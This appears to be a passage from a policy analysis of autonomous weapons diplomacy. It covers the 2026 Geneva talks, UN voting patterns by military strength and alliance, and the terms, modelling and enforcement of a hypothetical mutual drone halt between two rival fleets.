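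The United States wanted five more years of expert talks leading to a non-binding document. In a working paper summarised by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it argued that states could update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians.

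Russia had not announced its aims. On the first day of the talks, it blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel all hold that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

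Reports differ slightly on France and Germany's position. A Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters that France, Germany and Britain wanted to negotiate an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. But in October, France and Germany had joined 50 states in a call for a strict negotiating mandate, which Britain did not join (Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report). France and Germany were probably closer to the treaty's supporters than Britain was.

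China's aims are harder to read. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls its position strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban. In 2022 China listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. If a weapon needs all five to count, a ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. In 2021 UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, named India alongside Britain, the United States and Russia as a state that had blocked progress.

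The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the week. Reuters put the number of supporting states at around 100. The campaign also cites 130 supporters worldwide, which must include countries outside the convention.

The supporters then gave way on one phrase after another, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a detailed account by a writer who favours a treaty. On Friday night "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

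States gave themselves two years to draft an instrument and left its legal force open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted. The mandate does go further than the previous one, which asked experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But any member can still refuse to make the result binding.

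### Four years of votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No state has a veto there, and its resolutions are not binding. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament questions before the full Assembly does.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States that voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
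| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and the United States, among others |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The figures for 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and those for 2026 from Løvold. Vote totals differ slightly in the full Assembly, which adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The abstainers in 2023 were China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

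The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and has voted no since, but its view of a treaty changed less than its vote. Under President Joe Biden, the State Department had already said that trying to negotiate a binding instrument was "likely to fail", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It wanted states to clarify existing law first.

The wording of the resolutions has also become stronger. In 2025 the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 it called on them to "advance to negotiations". Israel's move from abstaining to voting no may partly be a response to this change. Donald Trump's return to office is a more likely cause of the American switch in 2025 than the resolution's wording, because campaigners found that year's text disappointingly mild.

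A separate resolution covers military AI in general, from planning software to weapons. The First Committee approved it in November 2025 by 166 to 5. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. This time, the US delegation objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control".

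### Strong states, weak states and their rivals

Military spending is a rough measure of military strength. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the ten biggest spenders in 2024 were the United States, China, Russia, Germany, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, France and Japan. Two of them voted no in October 2026, compared with three of the roughly 167 other countries that voted. The big spenders were therefore about ten times as likely to vote no, but eight of the ten did not, and some of those eight may have abstained, as China and Saudi Arabia did in 2023.

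A halt is an arrangement between two rivals, so a state's strength relative to the enemy it worries about is a better measure than its total spending.

Some rivals' positions match their military strength. India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, while Pakistan, which has the smaller army, has called for a ban since 2013. Pakistan told delegates at the Geneva conference that they faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Armenia, which lost a war to Azerbaijan's drones in 2020, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. So did the Philippines, whose ships regularly face larger Chinese forces at sea.

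By contrast, North Korea voted no and South Korea did not, even though the South is far richer and has more modern conventional forces. Iran abstained in 2023 although it was weaker than both of its main enemies, Israel and the United States. It had a practical reason to be wary of limits, since drones were one of its few ways of retaliating.

Ukraine has a similar reason. It fights a larger army with large numbers of drones, and Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish an attack without the link is therefore very useful to Ukraine, and the press has reported that fully autonomous systems are already in use there. Ukraine did not vote against the 2026 resolution, but the resolution would not have required it to give up any drones.

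Landmines are a clearer example of what a threatened state may do when a limit binds it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Each fears Russia, and mines are a cheap way to slow a bigger army. Autonomous drones might be another. Military weakness can therefore lead a state to want either protection from a weapon or the weapon itself.

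Several militarily capable states support rules on autonomous weapons even though they could lose from them. France, Germany and Italy, for example, all have advanced arms industries. In 2025 Brazil spoke for a group of states ready to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots points out that some of them had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

Positions have also changed faster than military strength does. In September 2025, 42 states said the existing draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. Hardly any of the new supporters can have become much weaker in that year, though some may have held this view all along and signed up only when campaigners or other governments asked them to.

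### Other reasons for a vote

Alliances explain many of the no votes by small states. Belarus depends on Russia and has let it station troops and missiles on its territory. Mali and Niger had military governments that had turned to Russia for help with security. North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted no in 2024, the year it signed a mutual defence treaty with Moscow. In 2026, the five opponents were Russia and two of its partners, and the United States and one of its partners. Their votes look more like two decisions than five, which leaves very little data for testing whether positions follow military strength.

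American allies have been more independent. In 2022, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia joined an American proposal to build on existing law, but none of them voted no with the United States in 2026.

Many supporters have nothing to give up. Costa Rica, Kiribati and Liechtenstein, which co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, have no armies. Their support is poor evidence of how a weak state with a dangerous neighbour would choose.

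Domestic politics probably explains why the United States changed its vote, but public opinion doesn't seem to explain why similar countries take different positions. A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 percent of British respondents wanted one. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany, yet Britain stayed out of the group they joined.

Strong and weak states alike could distrust verification. Outsiders can't inspect a drone's code, so a government that expects to keep its promises may fear that a treaty would restrain only itself. The American complaint about a separate legal regime for the states that ratify reflects a similar worry.

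SIPRI (2025) warns that the public debate hides much of the reasoning behind states' positions. States weigh several considerations but rarely raise them in the talks, so each can seem simply for or against a treaty. Vote counts also leave out this reasoning.

The supporters' conduct suggests that they want the strong states in the treaty. They had 98 states behind them, enough to bypass the consensus rule, because the convention lets a majority of members, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Instead, they spent the last night in Geneva making concessions to Russia and the United States. That makes sense if they want protection from those two countries' weapons, since a treaty without Russia and the United States would not provide it. Some may also have been reluctant to break with a forum they have used since 1980.

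### From a treaty to a halt

A state's position on a treaty is weak evidence of whether it would accept a halt in battle. A treaty could restrict what a state builds and how it fights for decades, whereas the halt over the strait lasts thirty minutes. Blue could oppose any treaty limiting its drones and still want a way to stop a fight that began with a glint of sunlight. Verification is also less of an obstacle to a halt than to a treaty.

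A vote in New York also commits a state to nothing, so a state that votes yes may still refuse a halt during a war. Whether it accepts one depends on what it holds at the time and what it expects to win, and neither affects its vote on a resolution. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in November, but two months earlier it had agreed to stop striking Kyiv if Ukraine stopped striking Moscow. It has refused longer and broader ceasefires, so that one pause shows only that its position in Geneva doesn't settle whether it will accept a halt.

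Direct exchanges between two rivals are better evidence. The United States and China have both drawn back from general declarations on military AI. China endorsed the first, at The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024, which the United States signed. Neither signed the third, in Spain in February 2026, and Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries did. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that in July the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare.

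Later, in September, the two governments agreed on the incident channel and planned the crisis memorandum. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

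According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks includes Bessent's stronger claim that the leaders agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. Without a text, such an agreement could require no more than a person who launches the drones and can recall them, which would allow almost everything either military is building.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to one limit on military AI, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Both probably gave up little, since neither had shown any sign of wanting to let AI make that decision. Both are, however, building drones that can choose their own targets.

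## Which terms could make a halt acceptable to both sides?

A mutual halt involves several choices, and most of them favour one side or the other. Blue, the stronger rival, might refuse a halt that Red could call at will but accept one that only a tripwire could start. The table gives illustrative terms for the strait, with two versions of each and a possible compromise.

| Term | Version that suits Blue | Version that suits Red | Possible compromise |
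|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Drones only | All weapons | Drones at once, crewed forces within ten minutes |
| Area | The strait alone | Every sea where the two meet | The strait and the bases that serve it |
| Length | Months, if both may rearm | Half an hour, if both may reload | Half an hour, longer only if both agree |
| Start | A tripwire set high | A signal from either side at any time | A low tripwire, plus three calls a month each |
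| Supply and movement in a short halt | No fresh aircraft | Free movement | Repairs, but no fresh aircraft in the strait |
| Watching | Targeting radar on | Targeting radar off | Cameras and search radar only |
| Notice before firing resumes | None | An hour | Ten minutes |
| Positions when it ends | Within range of each other | At home bases | Outside the strait, with a wait before either returns |
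| Payment | Red pays | Nobody pays | Depends on who is gaining ground |

### Weapons and area

A halt on drones alone would leave Blue free to attack with crewed ships and aircraft. Including crewed forces would protect Red better, but crews need time to receive the order. PILPG's *The Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook* (2013), an international lawyers' guide that draws on more than 200 agreements, notes that some ceasefires begin between a day and several months after signing, partly so that orders can reach the troops. Blue and Red could stop their drones at once and give crewed forces ten minutes to stop.

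Most ceasefires cover the whole country or countries at war. If this halt covered only the strait, Blue could keep attacking Red in the other seas where it has drones. If it covered every sea, Red could freeze all of Blue's operations by starting one clash. A circle drawn around the strait would include Red's airfields but not Blue's, an imbalance the terms could avoid by naming the bases covered.

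### Starting a halt

Unlimited calls for a halt would let Red escape every battle it was losing, but with three calls a month, it could escape only three and would have to fight out a fourth that month.

A tripwire halts the shooting without either side having to call for it, but the effect depends on how many shots trigger it. If it were set at fifty shots, Blue would fire about 48 of them before it had to stop. If it were set at ten, Blue would fire nine or ten and so win less.

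Either side can abuse these rules. If the tripwire has no monthly limit, Red can land troops on an islet and then start a halt by firing ten shots itself. With a limit, Blue can use up the month's halts on small clashes before a large attack. Having no limit seems safer, because both fleets would record who fired first, and it would soon be obvious if one side kept starting halts this way.

### What each side may do meanwhile

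A ban on fresh aircraft hurts Red more in a half-hour halt, while a ban on new drones hurts Blue more in a six-month halt. Repairs to command links help whichever side has just been attacked. Both sides need officers who can talk to each other.

PILPG's list of acts that ceasefires commonly forbid includes spying, recruiting soldiers, moving forces and acquiring arms. A ban on spying would defeat a halt between drones, since each fleet has to see that the other has stopped. But if they can watch each other, Blue's software could use the same half hour to assign a weapon to every Red aircraft. Turning off targeting radar would make this harder, and Red could usually detect a breach, but it wouldn't affect drones that aim by camera.

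### Ending a halt

Most ceasefire agreements have no expiry date. According to PILPG, a date pressures the parties to negotiate and removes the risk of locking them into the terms permanently. Blue would want an expiry date, because Red holds two islets and would be happy for the halt to continue. Agreements that allow renewal commonly require both sides' consent, and a rule like that would stop Red from extending this halt alone.

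If both sides know when a halt will end, they can prepare for it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) raises this problem for limits on AI development, where companies that expect a limit to lapse could spend its last months getting ready to race. Over the strait, both fleets would spend the last minute taking aim, and Blue's would then fire first. Ten minutes' notice would let Red's aircraft pull back. An even better term would have both fleets leave the strait during the halt and stay out long enough for Blue's aircraft to fly home and back. This would reduce both Blue's advantage in speed and Red's advantage in distance.

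Finke recommends that states be able to withdraw from an AI limit in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long, so the remaining members could respond before a newcomer caught up. By the same reasoning, Blue should have to give Red at least as much notice before leaving the whole agreement as Red needs to reprogram its drones and hide some of them.

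### Unequal duties and payment

PILPG finds that ceasefires often give the parties unequal duties, because the militarily stronger side can more easily walk away. The UN resolution used as the template for the 2006 ceasefire in Lebanon required Hezbollah to disarm but let Israel keep its weapons. Part of the reason is that states claim a right that armed groups lack, to use force on their own territory. Neither Blue nor Red could use that argument against the other.

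Equal duties don't guarantee equal results either. The 1994 ceasefire over Nagorno-Karabakh set the same terms for Azerbaijan, Armenia and the Karabakh forces, but Azerbaijan gained far more from the years that followed. Blue and Red should judge each rule by how it would affect the next battle, even if that means different limits for each side.

Compensation can make a halt acceptable when the other terms can't. If Blue is advancing, a halt means giving up ground it would otherwise take. No rule about reloading makes up for that, but fishing rights, money or one of the islets might.

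### The terms in numbers

The earlier model shows how much a term has to achieve for both sides to accept a halt. The table takes three of the model's cases and changes one number in each: A's current share of the prize (q), A's chance of winning if the halt collapses (p′), or the chance that it collapses (r). Both sides accept if A's expected share (H) falls within the range.

| Starting point | Term added | Change | H | Range for H | Result |
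|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B rearms during the pause | None | None | 0.725 | 0.75 to 0.90 | A refuses |
| B rearms during the pause | Ban on resupply | p′ rises from 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.90 | Both accept |
| B rearms during the pause | Better monitoring | r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.92 | Both accept, just |
| A repositions during the pause | None | None | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.90 | B refuses |
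| A repositions during the pause | Ban on repositioning | p′ falls from 1 to 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.75 to 0.90 | Both accept |
| A is still advancing | None | None | 0.70 | 0.75 to 0.90 | A refuses |
| A is still advancing | B hands over a tenth of the prize | q rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.90 | Both accept, just |

Neither ban has to work perfectly. A accepts as long as its chance of winning after the pause is at least 0.70, so B could smuggle in some supplies and A would still accept. B accepts as long as A's chance is at most 0.95.

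Monitoring can replace a ban on resupply because B's new weapons matter only if the fighting resumes. Monitoring can't make a halt acceptable to A while A is still advancing, because A then holds 0.2 less than it could expect to win. That gap is twice the losses it would suffer from the war, so A would refuse even a halt that was certain to last.

B can cover that gap with land or money, but money would cost B less. B would have to hand over land worth a tenth of the prize, because A might lose the land again if the halt collapsed. If B instead gave A money that A would keep whatever happened, it would only need to be worth a twentieth of the prize.

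### Do stronger terms make ceasefires last?

The best evidence on whether terms affect r comes from civil wars. Clayton and Sticher's *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* sorts written agreements from 1990 to 2019 into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is only a promise to stop fighting. A preliminary ceasefire adds a way to check compliance, such as monitors. A definitive ceasefire provides for fighters to demobilise and addresses the dispute itself. The paper then uses records of battle deaths to estimate how long each agreement held.

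Definitive ceasefires lasted longest, followed by preliminary ceasefires and then cessations of hostilities. The main comparison covers 190 agreements, of which 147 ended during the study, either in violence or because a new ceasefire replaced them. The estimates in Sticher's thesis imply that, at any given time, a preliminary ceasefire was about half as likely to end as a cessation of hostilities, and a definitive one about 30 percent as likely. If a single death counts as the end, almost 70 percent of cessations were over within three months, compared with 50 percent of preliminary and 30 percent of definitive ceasefires. Excluding truces meant to be short, such as those for a holiday or an election, didn't change the findings.

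The terms may be only part of the reason some ceasefires last, since enemies who can agree on demobilisation are probably closer to peace already. Definitive ceasefires with monitoring ended sooner than those without it, but Sticher suspects this result is biased against monitoring, perhaps because the parties ask for monitors in the hardest cases.

In Sudan, the government and southern rebels signed a truce in 2002, but renewed fighting threatened their talks early the next year. They then added a monitoring team, and the truce held until they made peace in 2005, as Sticher recounts. Progress in the talks may have helped sustain the truce as much as the monitors did.

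A halt between drones does not fit neatly into these classes. In *Ceasefires*, Clayton, Mason and colleagues (2025) use "ceasefire" only for a commitment to stop all violence between the parties. They class narrower promises, such as sparing critical infrastructure, as lesser steps that only contain the violence. A halt that stopped drones while crewed ships kept fighting would also be a lesser step.

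A halt that stopped every weapon would most resemble a cessation of hostilities, which PILPG's *Key Concepts* describes as temporary, generally short and without agreed monitoring. Such agreements break down soonest. Blue and Red could move the halt towards a preliminary ceasefire by having a joint commission study both fleets' records after each halt and by setting a date for talks.

Even a fragile truce may hold for thirty minutes, so the extra mechanisms matter less during the first half hour than they would if the two governments wanted to extend the halt for weeks.

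### What pauses in AI development suggest

Two recent papers model a pause in which unequal rival countries stop developing more powerful AI. They concern research rather than weapons in use, and their numbers are largely assumptions, but they address the same problem of stopping when the other side might not.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been copying most of its progress and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. So a follower that complied for a year before cheating would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that complied for two years would catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI had improved before the cheating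 began.

Inspections can deter cheating for a while. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from an honest pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A country caught cheating in time also gets 1.0, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

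Similarly, a weapons halt that was safe for Red in the first month might not be safe by the sixth, because Blue's factories would widen its lead even if the front line never moved. Unless the two governments capped their fleets, they would need to review the terms regularly.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The less the winner would gain over the loser, the less severe that catastrophe has to seem for both states to prefer stopping.

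Blue and Red could agree that each side gives back any ground it took in the hour before a halt. Winning the first minute or making a surprise landing just before a halt would then gain them less. Red would still keep the islets it seized last week.

Both papers also suggest that a clear gap between rivals can make stopping easier. Roussel and colleagues find racing most likely when the rivals are nearly level, because cutting a few corners could then decide who wins. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, too fast for a pause to begin at the original monitoring cost. But inequality can also make a halt harder. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control at stake in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the pause could last only 10.8 months. Roussel and colleagues likewise find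 conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

These results apply best to a flash war, which could harm both sides much as runaway AI could. If Blue expects to win a battle with few losses, the results apply poorly because Red would bear most of the harm.

### Could the stronger side just ignore the halt?

Suppose Blue accepts every compromise in the first table, then decides to destroy Red's forces in a surprise attack and orders its drones to ignore the signal. The halt now stops only Red, regardless of the rules about notice or reloading.

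One term could let Red's weapons resume if Blue's don't stop. For example, Red's drones could fire again if more than five Blue aircraft were still attacking twenty seconds after the halt signal. The drones could detect these aircraft with their own sensors, so jamming wouldn't prevent them from resuming fire.

This greatly lowers the trust that Red needs. In the earlier test, where Red could lose a reply worth 60 by stopping, it needed at least a 37.5 percent chance that Blue would obey. If Red lost only 6 of that 60 by waiting twenty seconds, a 6 percent chance would be enough. If Blue's first salvo destroyed half of Red's launchers, Red would lose 30 by waiting and the threshold would be 23 percent. Red could lower the threshold again by keeping some missiles hidden and outside the halt.

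Under this rule, Blue could keep attacking with five aircraft if the limit were five, but if the limit were zero, three jammed drones would restart the war. The rule also leaves the decision to resume firing to software, which is how the fight over the strait grew.

Inspectors could instead try to catch Blue preparing to cheat by testing whether its drones still obey the signal. In Gan's figures, a 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating a losing choice on average, but a government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 5 percent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and that monitoring would cost more than four times what each country gains from the pause. A state that a single attack could ruin may find a 68 percent success rate intolerable, even if its rival has no reason to cheat.

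Blue could also make a promise that it would be hurt by breaking. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might reassure rivals if AI gave it overwhelming power, and finds two problems with such promises. The gain from breaking one might far exceed any damage to the country's reputation, especially if its own voters didn't mind, and a later government might want different things from the one that promised. The paper adds that rivals who are unsure of American intentions need less reassurance than rivals who expect the worst. Red may also need less reassurance if the halt includes the twenty-second rule. A public promise is unlikely to persuade Red that Blue would obey 90 percent of the time, but with that rule Red might only need to believe that Blue would obey 6 percent of the time.

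An outside power can sometimes restrain the stronger side. According to PILPG, British threats to intervene on Egypt's side in 1949, together with American pressure, led Israel to make concessions it might otherwise have refused. But outside powers follow their own interests, and they would need days to respond to an attack that could be over in hours.

Red could learn about Blue's intentions by asking for the twenty-second rule. Blue would give up little by accepting it as long as its own weapons stopped, so a refusal might suggest that Blue wanted to keep the option of a surprise attack. But Blue might also refuse because it feared that six aircraft with broken radios would restart the fighting.
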